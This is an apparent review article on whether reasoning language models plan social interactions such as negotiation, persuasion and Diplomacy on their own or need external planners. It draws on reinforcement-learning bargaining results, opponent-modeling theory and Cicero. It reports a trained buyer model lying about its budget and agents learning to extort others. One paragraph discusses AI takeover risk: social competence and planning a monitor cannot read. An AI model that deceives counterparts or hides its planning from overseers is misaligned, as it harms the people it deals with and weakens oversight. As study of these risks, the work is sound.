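# Do reasoning models plan social interaction themselves, or do they still need an external planner?

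## Social planning, external planners and the question between them

Social planning means deciding what to say or offer when the result depends on how someone else responds. Language models now do this when they bargain over prices, try to change people's opinions, or play games that involve alliances and deception. Some of the best-known earlier systems separated planning from conversation. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, combined a language model with a separate program that chose its moves. Developers have since trained language models to reason at length before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether these models still gain anything from a separate planner.

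### One bottle of cologne

A sale between two language models shows what the planning involves. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model buy a bottle of cologne from another. The list price was $70. The buyer could spend at most $56, the bottle had cost the seller $23.24, and neither could see the other's figure. The buyer opened at $50 and the seller asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56, saying this was its maximum, and the seller accepted. The surplus, which is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept, was $32.76, and the seller got all of it.

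The researchers ran the same sale with a copy of the buyer they had trained on 802 other products. The trained buyer opened at $10. The seller refused and said it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller countered with $35, and the buyer offered $30, falsely claiming it could go no higher. The seller accepted, which left the buyer with 79 percent of the surplus.

To get that result, a buyer has to infer the seller's limit, pick an opening offer that shifts the seller's expectations without ending the negotiation, foresee the likely replies, and revise when the actual reply arrives. The trained buyer's private notes contain some of this. Before offering $25, it wrote that it would try $28 next if the seller refused. But it never offered $28, and it described $30 as well above the seller's cost, which it had never seen. The final price was the floor the seller had named in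 its first reply, so the low opening offer probably affected the price more than the later persuasion did.

The counterpart is the other party in the interaction, whether a person or an AI system. An opponent model represents what the counterpart knows and wants and how it will respond. It can be a table of probabilities, a few lines of notes, or a second language model simulating the counterpart. Search means generating several possible moves, simulating what follows each, and choosing one based on the results. A rollout is one run of the interaction, simulated or actual, from a given point to its end. Planning theory of mind is the skill of using a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change what they do.

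A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. An external planner is a component outside the model's reasoning that chooses or ranks moves. A hybrid system combines a language model with an external planner. Internalized planning happens inside a single model, in its written reasoning or in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

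### Four kinds of external planner

The simplest device is a prompt template that forces the model to plan. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, from price to warranty. In some runs, a template required each side to name a term it would give up, a term it wanted in return, and a concrete package before it made each offer. Among negotiators who had a summary of the other side's priorities, 13 percent of talks failed to reach a deal without the template and 20 percent failed with it. The deals they did reach wasted about as much potential benefit either way. With 100 negotiations per condition, the rise in failures could be due to chance. The finding that the template didn't make deals more efficient is firmer. A template is also barely external, since researchers supply only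 the form of the plan and the model still does all the thinking.

Search over simulated dialogue adds actual computation. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a bargainer for repeated negotiations. At each turn, the bargainer's own model drafts five strategies and a message for each. A language model called the opponent model reads the record of past dealings and plays the counterpart. The system simulates the rest of the negotiation for each message and sends the one that earned the most. Negotiations last up to ten turns, so one early move can take dozens of model calls. The method depends on the quality of its opponent model, though the researchers prove that the loss from a poor one grows no faster than the sum of its errors over the counterpart's turns. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy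 Planning* (2023) describes an earlier, related method that searches a tree of possible conversations over a fixed list of dialogue actions, using one prompted language model to simulate the conversation and estimate how promising each branch is.

A solver or belief calculator replaces simulated talk with mathematics. In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), a classical solver sets the numbers and a language model writes the accompanying messages. Its price offers follow a concession curve:

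price(t) = r + (1 − t^(1/β)) × (a − r)

Here r is the agent's own limit, a is its opening offer, t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and β sets how quickly it concedes. A cologne buyer with a limit of $56 and an opening offer of $10 would have offered $21.50 at the halfway point with β at 0.5, and about $42.50 with β at 2. The same agent narrows its estimate of the counterpart's limit whenever the counterpart flatly rejects a price. This inference can be wrong, because a seller may reject a price it could accept. The cologne seller refused $25, which was above its cost, because it hoped for more, and a planner that took $25 to be below the seller's limit would have overestimated that limit. Such planners take little compute, however. The equilibrium-based agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026), which recomputes its beliefs from the history of play, needs less than a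 millisecond for a typical move.

Belief calculators either only make inferences or also pass their results to a simple rule that chooses an action. The system in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) keeps a probability for each of the six possible ways the counterpart could rank three items. A language model scores how well the conversation so far fits each ranking, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities, and further modules list the possible divisions of the goods and pick an action. With ten items there are more than 3.6 million rankings, so *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), which applies a similar calculation at every round, suggests approximations.

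Finally, a separately trained strategy model can advise the dialogue model. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) uses a small language model to predict which dialogue strategy the larger one should use next. *EPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a strategy model to give advice in free text instead. The dialogue model is left unchanged and need not follow the advice. *Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains a persuader's planner against planners for the party resisting persuasion, so that the opposition grows stronger as the persuader does.

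### Training on how the conversation ends

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcome of a whole conversation instead of a single reply. The model needs thousands of practice conversations, usually with a simulated counterpart, which is a language model or program that stands in for the other party. In the cologne experiment, the reward for a deal was the buyer's share of the surplus, from 0 for paying the full $56 to 1 for paying the seller's cost. Talks that ended without a deal earned 0, and an offer above the budget earned −1. No human or machine judge graded the individual lines.

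Liu, Chen and colleagues turned these rewards into learning with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second model to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains why that is hard for long reasoning: the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start, so an early fragment says little about the end. GRPO does without the predictor. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

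score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the buyer negotiates for the cologne eight times. Six attempts end at $56 and earn a reward of 0, and two end at $30 and earn 0.79. The two good attempts then score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so training makes the wording of the good attempts a little more likely and the wording of the other six a little less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues used 64 products per training step with eight attempts each, or 512 negotiations.

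The comparison is crude because it gives a foolish remark in a successful conversation the same credit as the offer that made it succeed. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) describes this limit for tasks that are much too easy or too hard. A buyer that paid $56 for the cologne every time would never learn from those attempts that it could pay less.

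Reinforcement learning does not by itself favor single models over hybrids. Wang, Li and colleagues also used multi-turn interactions for training, but they trained the strategy model and had another language model mark which advice had been critical to the result.

### Three meanings of "internalized"

Liu, Chen and colleagues write that their buyer "internalizes strategic discipline" and needs no external module. Such a claim can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

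The claim that reasoning models plan social interaction themselves can mean that a single model matches the results of a hybrid system. In this sense the claim is only about scores, because a model might match a search-based bargainer by opening low and holding firm, without simulating the counterpart.

Planning without an external planner can mean that the model performs the planner's computation in its written reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this by asking one model, in one query, to brainstorm strategies, imagine each negotiation through to its end, estimate the rewards and choose a strategy. With Qwen3 as the buyer, this gained 2.6 points over plain prompting, while the full external search gained 10.0. The external search made far more model calls, so part of the gap reflects its extra computation. Written reasoning can also resemble planning without affecting what the model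 does, as the cologne buyer's abandoned $28 offer suggests.

Or it can mean that the model carries the skill in its weights, so that it makes good moves without spelling out why. The belief calculator with six orderings is a deliberate attempt at this, since its designers trained a language model to output the probabilities that the separate Bayesian module had produced. The cologne buyer is probably another example, because during training it had at most 300 tokens (word fragments) per turn for its notes and message together, which left little room for playing out several negotiations in full.

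### When a planner is redundant

An external planner is redundant for a model if adding it to that same model, at comparable computing cost, no longer improves outcomes.

Each part of this test excludes a common but misleading comparison. Requiring "the same model" rules out comparing a strong model alone with a weak one that has a planner. It also means that the headline result of Liu, Chen and colleagues doesn't settle whether a planner is redundant. Their trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77, against 0.40 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 at high reasoning, which shows that training on outcomes helps a great deal. But the experiment didn't test whether the trained buyer would do better still with a planner.

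"Comparable computing cost" matters most for search. If a planner multiplies the number of model calls by fifty, the single model should get a similar amount of compute, either to reason longer or to make several attempts and pick one. A solver that runs in a millisecond needs no adjustment, and even a small gain from it would count. "Outcomes" means deals, surplus, games won or minds changed, not how well a plan reads. The answer also applies only to the planner, task and counterparts in question. If a trade template or a badly built search fails to help, that is only weak evidence that a good search would fail too.

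### The two positions

Those who expect a single model to suffice point first to results from reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that external price calculators take over the core of the bargaining from the model. Their own buyer learned from the reward alone to open low, avoid deadlock and stay within budget. DeepSeek-AI tried to train its reasoning model with tree search but had difficulty, because text offers far more continuations than a chess position and a reliable judge of unfinished answers was hard to train. It reports that reinforcement learning worked instead, by strengthening the model's "in-context search abilities". The company adds that tree search can still help when the model is in use, and that its own failure does not show the approach to be hopeless. Another argument is that in a system like that of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a language model plays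 the counterpart, so a language model could already produce whatever the search reveals about the counterpart.

Those who favor an external planner reply that a model can have knowledge without being able to organize it into a plan. Cosentino and colleagues found that models could describe a counterpart's priorities accurately and still fail to bargain with them. They recommend explicit search over sequences of offers, but also training on whole negotiations, so their work partly supports both sides. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that a model sometimes did worse with extra thinking time than with no thinking at all, whereas simulating the counterpart helped across several model families. They also prove that no single strategy is best against every counterpart in their games. This supports an external planner less than it seems to, because in a one-off negotiation the proof applies equally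 to a strategy that uses search. It is a reason to learn from repeated dealings, which either design could do. Wang, Li and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that training the talking model itself may narrow its abilities, while a separate strategist can improve without affecting the talking model's general abilities.

So far, the evidence for the two positions comes mostly from different kinds of models. The strongest single-model result comes from a model trained on bargaining outcomes, with no planner added. The results for search come from general-purpose models without that training. Adding search to a model already trained on whole negotiations would test whether such a model still needs an external planner.

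The answer bears on the risk that an AI system could gain power against people's wishes, because many ways of doing so depend on influencing people. Takeover-relevant social competence is the ability to win help, trust or compliance from people or AI systems at a scale and for a length of time that could help an AI gain power. A safety test of the model alone can measure most of this ability if external planners are redundant, but will understate it if they are not. The shortfall is part of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a safety test measures and what the model can do with better training, tools or search. The search method of Liu, Wang and colleagues doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can query a model could add it after testing. Operators can at least log and switch off the separate parts of a hybrid system. Planning skill in the weights is present wherever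 the model is used, and the model may use it without writing a plan that a monitor could read.

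## What theory says about replacing search with a trained model

The idea that one trained model could do a planner's work comes largely from board-game programs that alternate between search and training. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every available move. Searching over a policy's candidate moves usually yields a better policy. Training the model to imitate that better policy stores the improvement in its weights, and search can then start again from the stronger model. If this repeats until search no longer changes the policy, the planner is redundant, at least for that game and those opponents.

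### One turn of the loop

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use a version in which a move's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × Q)

Here Q is the average reward from rollouts that begin with that move, and β sets how strongly the search favors high rewards.

Suppose that before any training, the cologne buyer opens at $50 in 80 percent of negotiations and at $10 in the other 20 percent, and that rollouts score 0 after the $50 opening and 0.79 after the $10 opening, as in the two negotiations described earlier. With β at 3, search raises the probability of the $10 opening from 20 to 73 percent. After training on negotiations played this way, the buyer opens at $10 about 73 percent of the time without any rollouts. A second round of search and training raises this to 97 percent, and a third adds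 almost nothing.

All this depends on accurate rollouts. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. If the simulated seller were more patient than the real one, the same calculation would train the buyer just as strongly to make an opening offer that ends the talks.

### Board-game programs with and without search

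AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, is the standard example. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. A tree search repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, uses the network to evaluate it, and averages the evaluations back along the path. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choice of moves and the actual winner. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

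After 29 million games against itself, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75 percent of games, so the network alone would almost never have beaten the full program. But training had made the network alone nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), an earlier version that had used search to defeat the European champion.

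Chess shows the same pattern. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, which builds on AlphaZero's design. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that was trained on written records of board games and then used to guide a tree search.

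| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (Silver and colleagues) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero, chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1,777 from move probabilities; 1,992 from position values | 2,470 with 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2,292 from move probabilities; 2,418 from position values | 2,858 with 400 simulations |
| Language model, chess (Schultz and colleagues) | 2,923 | 2,988 with 100 simulations; 3,209 with 2,000 |

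The three papers use different rating pools, so only figures from the same paper are comparable. The figures come from networks built for board games between 2017 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current reasoning models plan.

Leela's network without search (2,418) nearly matched AlphaZero with search (2,470), so a better network can make up for a missing planner. Search still added 440 points to Leela's rating. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of positions searched, and that among several networks, the stronger ones gained from search at much the same rate as the weaker ones.

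The remaining gap has two possible explanations. One is that a network can't fully learn what a good search does. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on 15.3 billion move evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had produced the evaluations, and they concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach. The other is that AlphaZero's training never required a network that could play alone. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) argues that the network only has to be good enough for the search built on it to play well, and describes a changed training method that produced a much stronger network without search. So part of the gap probably reflects how these programs were trained rather than a limit on what a network can learn.

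Schultz and colleagues also trained their model to search on its own by writing out a tree of moves, replies and evaluations in a single answer. In one position, the model first rated a move that didn't win highest, then switched to the only winning move after writing out its three best lines one move deeper. The longer the written search, the better the model played. This is the closest board-game parallel to a reasoning model that plans in its chain of thought. But the researchers measured the external search in simulations and the written search in tokens, so the results don't show which uses computing power more efficiently. The model also learned from search trees that a chess engine had annotated, and no such engine exists for conversation.

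### Why conversation is harder than chess

Unlike chess players, who both see the whole board, the cologne buyer cannot see the seller's cost, and the same offer can be generous or insulting depending on that cost. Each offer also reveals information. From an opening bid of $50, the seller learns that the buyer can pay at least $50. Search can still work when information is hidden. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* reports that search with a learned model of the hidden state found stronger policies in Deal-or-No-Deal, a family of bargaining games, both during training and in play. But the search has to track what each side might know as well as what has happened.

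The counterpart also adapts, and may not play well. AlphaZero's search assumes an opponent as strong as itself. This is a safe assumption in chess, because a move that holds up against the best reply also holds up against worse ones. It is not safe in bargaining, where an offer that a perfectly rational seller would accept may offend a real one, and both sides can lose if they fail to agree.

Conversation also has far more options than chess. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, and a search can consider all of them. Nobody can list every message a negotiator might send, so a conversation planner searches only the few that a language model proposes. If none of those is good, simulating them accurately doesn't help.

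Finally, the rules of chess provide an exact simulator. A learned substitute can be nearly as accurate. Schultz and colleagues' model predicted the next position correctly in 99.6 percent of cases on randomly generated boards unlike anything in normal play. No comparable rules determine how a person reacts to a message. Schultz and colleagues also leave open how to design good value functions (estimates of how well things are going) for general conversation. Bargaining is easier to score because the final price is an exact measure, but it still lacks a reliable simulation of the other party.

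None of this clearly favors an external planner. A bad simulator degrades both search and the practice conversations a single model would learn from.

### No policy is best against every counterpart

Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose search-based bargainer the previous section described, prove three results about such games. The first is that, in a single negotiation, for any policy there is some counterpart against which it earns at most 1/M of the achievable reward, where M is the number of messages it could send.

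The proof constructs that counterpart using the opening message that the policy is least likely to send. With M possible messages, the policy sends this one with a probability of at most 1/M. If an offer comes with exactly that message, the counterpart accepts any terms that don't leave it worse off. Otherwise it ends the talks. With 1,000 possible messages, the policy earns on average at most a thousandth of what a negotiator who knew the required message would get.

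Real counterparts rarely behave like this, but a milder version of the problem is common. One seller may walk out at a $10 opening offer that another would counter with $30, and a buyer meeting either of them for the first time can't choose an opening that suits both.

The same construction also applies to a hybrid system, because its first message follows some probability distribution too. Adapting during the conversation doesn't help, because the counterpart ends the game after one offer. Over many negotiations, the result applies only to a system that repeats one fixed strategy, but the researchers' definition lets a policy depend on the record of earlier negotiations.

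### What the regret guarantee covers

Their second result is about learning over repeated games through smooth fictitious play. A player counts how often the counterpart has chosen each action, adds a little random noise to the expected rewards, and picks the action with the highest resulting value. Regret is the total reward that the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight, minus what the player actually earned. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that expected regret over T games grows no faster than the square root of T. The bound on average regret per game therefore shrinks toward zero, halving each time the number of games quadruples.

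The proof is for games in which each side picks one action from a list, and the full bound also depends on the length of that list. With A actions, average regret is of the order of

√(log A / T)

Ignoring constant factors, getting this down to 0.1 takes about 160 games when the player chooses among five strategies, and about 345,000 when the player chooses among all possible 300-token messages from a 100,000-token vocabulary. That is a good reason to plan over a handful of strategies instead of exact wordings. The guarantee also requires the player to work out what every alternative would have earned, but a buyer whose $10 opening failed doesn't learn how the seller would have answered $20. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that exact counting and exact optimization are impossible in natural language. Their bargainer only approximates both steps, so the square-root guarantee supports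 the design but doesn't apply to the system they built.

A player can also have low regret and still play poorly in social settings, because regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores higher in any single round whatever the other player does, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who always defects has no regret, even if cooperating early would have led the other player to keep cooperating. Much of social planning aims to influence what the other side does later, which this guarantee does not cover.

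Low regret also doesn't require an external planner. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) reports that in many simple repeated decisions and games, the regret of language models acting alone grew more slowly than the number of rounds when the models could see what each option would have earned. It links this behavior to follow-the-perturbed-leader, the algorithm that underlies the proof for smooth fictitious play.

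### How errors in the opponent model add up

The third result is the most relevant to search. It assumes that at each of the counterpart's turns, the opponent model's predictions are within ε of the counterpart's true behavior in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of any set of replies. If ε is 0.04, the model misjudges the chance of acceptance, or of any other kind of reply, by at most four percentage points.

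The theorem bounds the error in a policy's estimated value by the sum of these ε. A negotiation of ten turns gives the counterpart five. With an error of 0.04 at each, the simulated value of any policy is within

0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.20

of its true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each turn there is at most a 4 percent chance that the simulated conversation departs from the real one, and once it has departed, the reward can be off by at most 1. So a policy that earns 0.60 in simulation earns somewhere between 0.40 and 0.80 in reality.

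Acting on the model is riskier than evaluating one policy with it. A search picks the policy that looks best in simulation, and that policy may look best partly because the model overrates it. Its loss against the truly best policy is the sum of three parts:

- the true value of the best policy minus its simulated value, at most 0.20
- the simulated value of the best policy minus that of the chosen one, at most 0, since the chosen policy looks best in simulation
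- the simulated value of the chosen policy minus its true value, at most 0.20

The loss is therefore at most 0.40, twice the sum of the errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues state the bound as the sum itself, which here would be 0.20, but their proof doesn't establish that. Its last step relies on the fact that taking a maximum cannot enlarge an error, which shows that the best achievable value in simulation is within 0.20 of the best achievable value in reality. It leaves out the further gap between the chosen policy's value in simulation and its value in reality.

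A small example shows that the factor of two matters. Suppose a buyer makes one offer at a fixed price, in one of two wordings, and earns 1 if the seller accepts. The seller would actually accept the first wording with probability 0.54 and the second with probability 0.461. The opponent model estimates these probabilities at 0.50 and 0.501, so each estimate is off by 0.04. The search therefore picks the second wording and loses 0.079, almost double the stated limit of 0.04. The correction doesn't affect the paper's broader point that the loss grows in proportion to the errors and doesn't explode as the conversation gets longer.

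The bigger problem is that ε is hard to keep small in natural language, because the theorem compares complete replies. An opponent model that predicted every acceptance correctly but phrased its replies differently from the real seller could have an ε near 1, and five such errors would give a bound of 5 on a scale that ends at 1. The bound also assumes a search over every possible policy, whereas the actual bargainer compares five messages and plays out the rest of the negotiation with its ordinary policy. The theorem explains why a better opponent model should help, but it can't guarantee that a particular negotiator will perform well.

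The bound also doesn't depend on where the opponent model is. It still applies when a reasoning model simulates the seller's replies in its own chain of thought, using the ε of that simulation.

### Single models that adapt

A trained model can adapt its strategy to its opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use rock-paper-scissors as an example in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*. Playing each option a third of the time is safe, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. They generated many opponents, from random players to near-perfect ones, and trained a reinforcement-learning algorithm to beat each one. They then trained one transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the records of that learning. The transformer exploits unfamiliar opponents by using the history of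 play, with no search and no change to its weights.

Weis and colleagues found something similar in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Their agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against simple programs with random strategies, and had to work out from the moves alone which kind they were facing. They learned to identify a program's strategy within a game and switch to the best response. The agents also learned to cooperate with each other, whether they were trained with rollouts inside their own sequence model or by an ordinary method without rollouts. Cooperation collapsed when the researchers told the agents who they were playing or removed the variety of opponents. Varied practice mattered more than search here, though the networks were small and the game had only two moves and no language.

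An agent that adapts to others can be exploited. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the adapting agent, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share. A planner that searches for the best response to a counterpart's past behavior seems equally vulnerable, because the counterpart can choose that behavior to influence the planner's response.

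These results remove the theoretical objection to a single adaptive model, but they don't show that current reasoning models adapt this well. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' own trials, a general-purpose model mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations, even with access to its past ones.

### When search misleads

Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, built both designs into one system. Their transformer chooses moves, predicts the opponent's moves and estimates how well the game is going, all from the history of play. It can act directly or first simulate a few steps ahead for every legal move. They prove that the search never makes the policy worse against the opponent the model has recognized. They also prove that the model treats an unfamiliar opponent as the most similar one from its training. Together, these results imply that when the opponent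 is unfamiliar, the guarantee covers only play against that similar opponent. The actual opponent may respond differently, and the search would miss this because it relies on the same model's predictions.

In practice, Jing and colleagues found that search alone was "not always effective", because its predictions of the opponent and its value estimates were imprecise. Their system follows the search only when the predicted return passes a threshold, and otherwise uses the trained policy. They report that this combination adapted better and more steadily than competing methods. This result supports keeping a planner, as long as the system also has a rule for when to ignore it.

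A wrong opponent model can also prevent its own correction. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee the observations needed to fix it. A buyer convinced that the cologne seller will never go below $50 has no reason to offer $30, and so never finds out that $30 would have worked. Liu, Wang and colleagues partly address this by instructing their opponent model to predict the outcome most favorable to the bargainer whenever it is uncertain. This encourages bold offers that test the counterpart, but it deliberately makes the predictions less accurate, which loosens the error bound.

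Even a good opponent model may add little against some counterparts. Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied a foraging game in which players see only part of the map. Inferring a rival's goal helped against rivals competing for the same resources, including a type the learner had never met. In well-trained scenarios, the advantage disappeared against an opponent that was tracking the learner. Part of the benefit came from steadier training rather than inference during play, and a single model could keep that part after training. Foraging is very different from negotiation, but a seller trying to work out the buyer's limit is more like the tracking opponent than the rival forager.

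## Systems built with a separate planner

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, is still the standard example of a hybrid system. In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and compete for supply centers, the territories that count as points. Each turn, pairs of players negotiate privately, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. No promise is binding. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so players mostly discuss who will help whom.

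### How Cicero chose its moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Cicero, a program that first predicts what the other players will do. An imitation model trained on human games estimates how likely a player is to choose each set of orders, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. The training data came from 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included messages.

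Imitation alone was brittle, because such a model can pick up accidental links between what people write and how they move. Cicero therefore corrected the predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL, which assumes that players want good results but also tend to play as people usually do. With everyone else's moves held fixed, the predicted probability of a move is proportional to

human probability × exp(Q / λ)

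Here Q is the move's expected result for that player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. This is the search formula from the previous section with 1/λ in place of β, but it starts from a fixed model of human play instead of the program's own latest policy.

Suppose an ally has promised support, and people who write such messages keep their word 90 percent of the time. Breaking the promise would raise the ally's expected score by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of betrayal rises from 10 to 23 percent, and with λ at 0.03 it rises to 76 percent. Cicero relied on this calculation, which gives a promise less weight when the ally would gain by breaking it, and didn't separately predict whether a message was deceptive.

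Each player's best move depends on the others' moves, so piKL repeats the calculation for all players and averages the results. Cicero then chooses its best response to the other players' predicted moves, giving only a little weight to how closely its own move matches human play.

The Q values came from a model that learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play). The researchers kept this training close to human play because an earlier program that learned purely from self-play did badly with human allies. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so Cicero's opponent model predicted other players' orders but did not generate their possible replies.

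In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce, and its next move depended on the reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85 percent chance that England would withdraw its fleet, and withdrew its own. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero estimated about a 90 percent chance of an attack and attacked first. When England also asked it to vacate two provinces, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have exposed it too much.

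### From a plan to a message

The planner passed its choice to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model as an intent, which is a list of orders for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. Cicero's orders were the ones it meant to play. For the recipient, the planner picked the orders that were best for Cicero from those the recipient was fairly likely to choose. The language model then wrote a message to match the intent.

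To train this link, the researchers needed an intent for every human message in their data. Players' final orders didn't reliably show that intent, since a player might have lied or changed plans later. So the researchers trained a second model on exchanges that looked truthful and used it to predict, for each message, what both players would have done if the conversation had ended there.

Experts rated the resulting messages in 126 game situations. When the language model was given neither the board nor the plan, 76 percent of its messages were consistent with what Cicero was about to do. Giving it the board raised this to 83 percent, and also giving it the plan raised it to 93 percent. These ratings measure what the planner added to the messages, but not how many games Cicero would have won without the planner.

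Several filters then removed bad messages. Sixteen classifiers caught 83 percent of the nonsensical messages in a small test, and another filter dropped messages that contradicted the plan. Because Cicero wrote from its real plan, it could reveal an attack to the target. To reduce this risk, a further filter recalculated everyone's likely moves after each candidate message and discarded messages that lowered Cicero's expected score.

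### Strong moves, weaker persuasion

Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know that it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. An even split among seven players would give each about 14 percent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

That record doesn't show how much good moves and good communication each contributed. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* by running 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven copies could communicate. The most useful form of communication, messages limited to moves, gained about 0.2 supply centers over random messages from old games, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers.

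The researchers also ran 24 games with people, who knew that an AI was taking part. Cicero won 20. To measure persuasion, the researchers had players enter their planned orders before each negotiation. An attempt succeeded if the recipient then made a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts on other people, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero's attempts on people. Cicero was also harder to persuade than people were. People succeeded in 8.6 percent of their attempts to change its orders.

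People also broke commitments more often than Cicero did. An automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 1.5 percent of messages between people, 1.2 percent of people's messages to Cicero, and 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were genuine. Yet people still suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the share for messages from other people.

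Both gaps partly reflect how Meta built Cicero. Its messages followed its real plans, so it was largely honest by design. It also proposed moves that the recipient was already fairly likely to make, so it probably had fewer chances to change anyone's mind. Distrust may also have mattered, since by the end of a game people could usually tell which players were programs. The low persuasion rate is therefore not a general limit on planners, but the victories show that a system can win a social game by predicting and choosing moves well, without being especially persuasive.

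Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. It didn't model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. The language models that have since played Diplomacy unaided don't have this restriction.

### Planning what a message should do

Many later planners choose among dialogue acts, which are labels for what a message should do, such as proposing a counter price or making a logical appeal. GDP-Zero, the system in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, tries to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. Its search runs entirely on gpt-3.5-turbo, which also simulates the person being persuaded. To estimate progress, GDP-Zero inserts a direct question about donating into the simulated conversation, samples ten answers, and scores them from −1 for a refusal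 to 1 for a donation. It then picks the act that the search visited most often and sends the best message it has already written for that act.

Without the planner, the same model answers directly. Over 154 test turns, a ChatGPT judge chose the planned reply over the direct one 59 percent of the time when the search ran 50 simulations, which took 740 seconds. With five simulations, the split was about even. In live conversations, the researchers limited the search to ten simulations, or about 35 seconds. People rated this version more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5). Their stated probability of donating was 0.79 with the planner and 0.73 without it, a difference too small to be reliable with 75 participants.

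Trained plug-in planners, such as PPDPP, the small strategy predictor from the first section, run their simulations in advance. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that these planners trained against language models with fixed instructions, which didn't improve as the planner did. Their own planner trains against several resisters of different skill. It also receives an estimate of the resisting party's emotion, goal and likely next action, which a prompted language model infers from the conversation. Any reward the planner earns is an equal loss for the resister. This reward scheme fits haggling over a price, but it doesn't account for the risk that both sides lose when talks fail.

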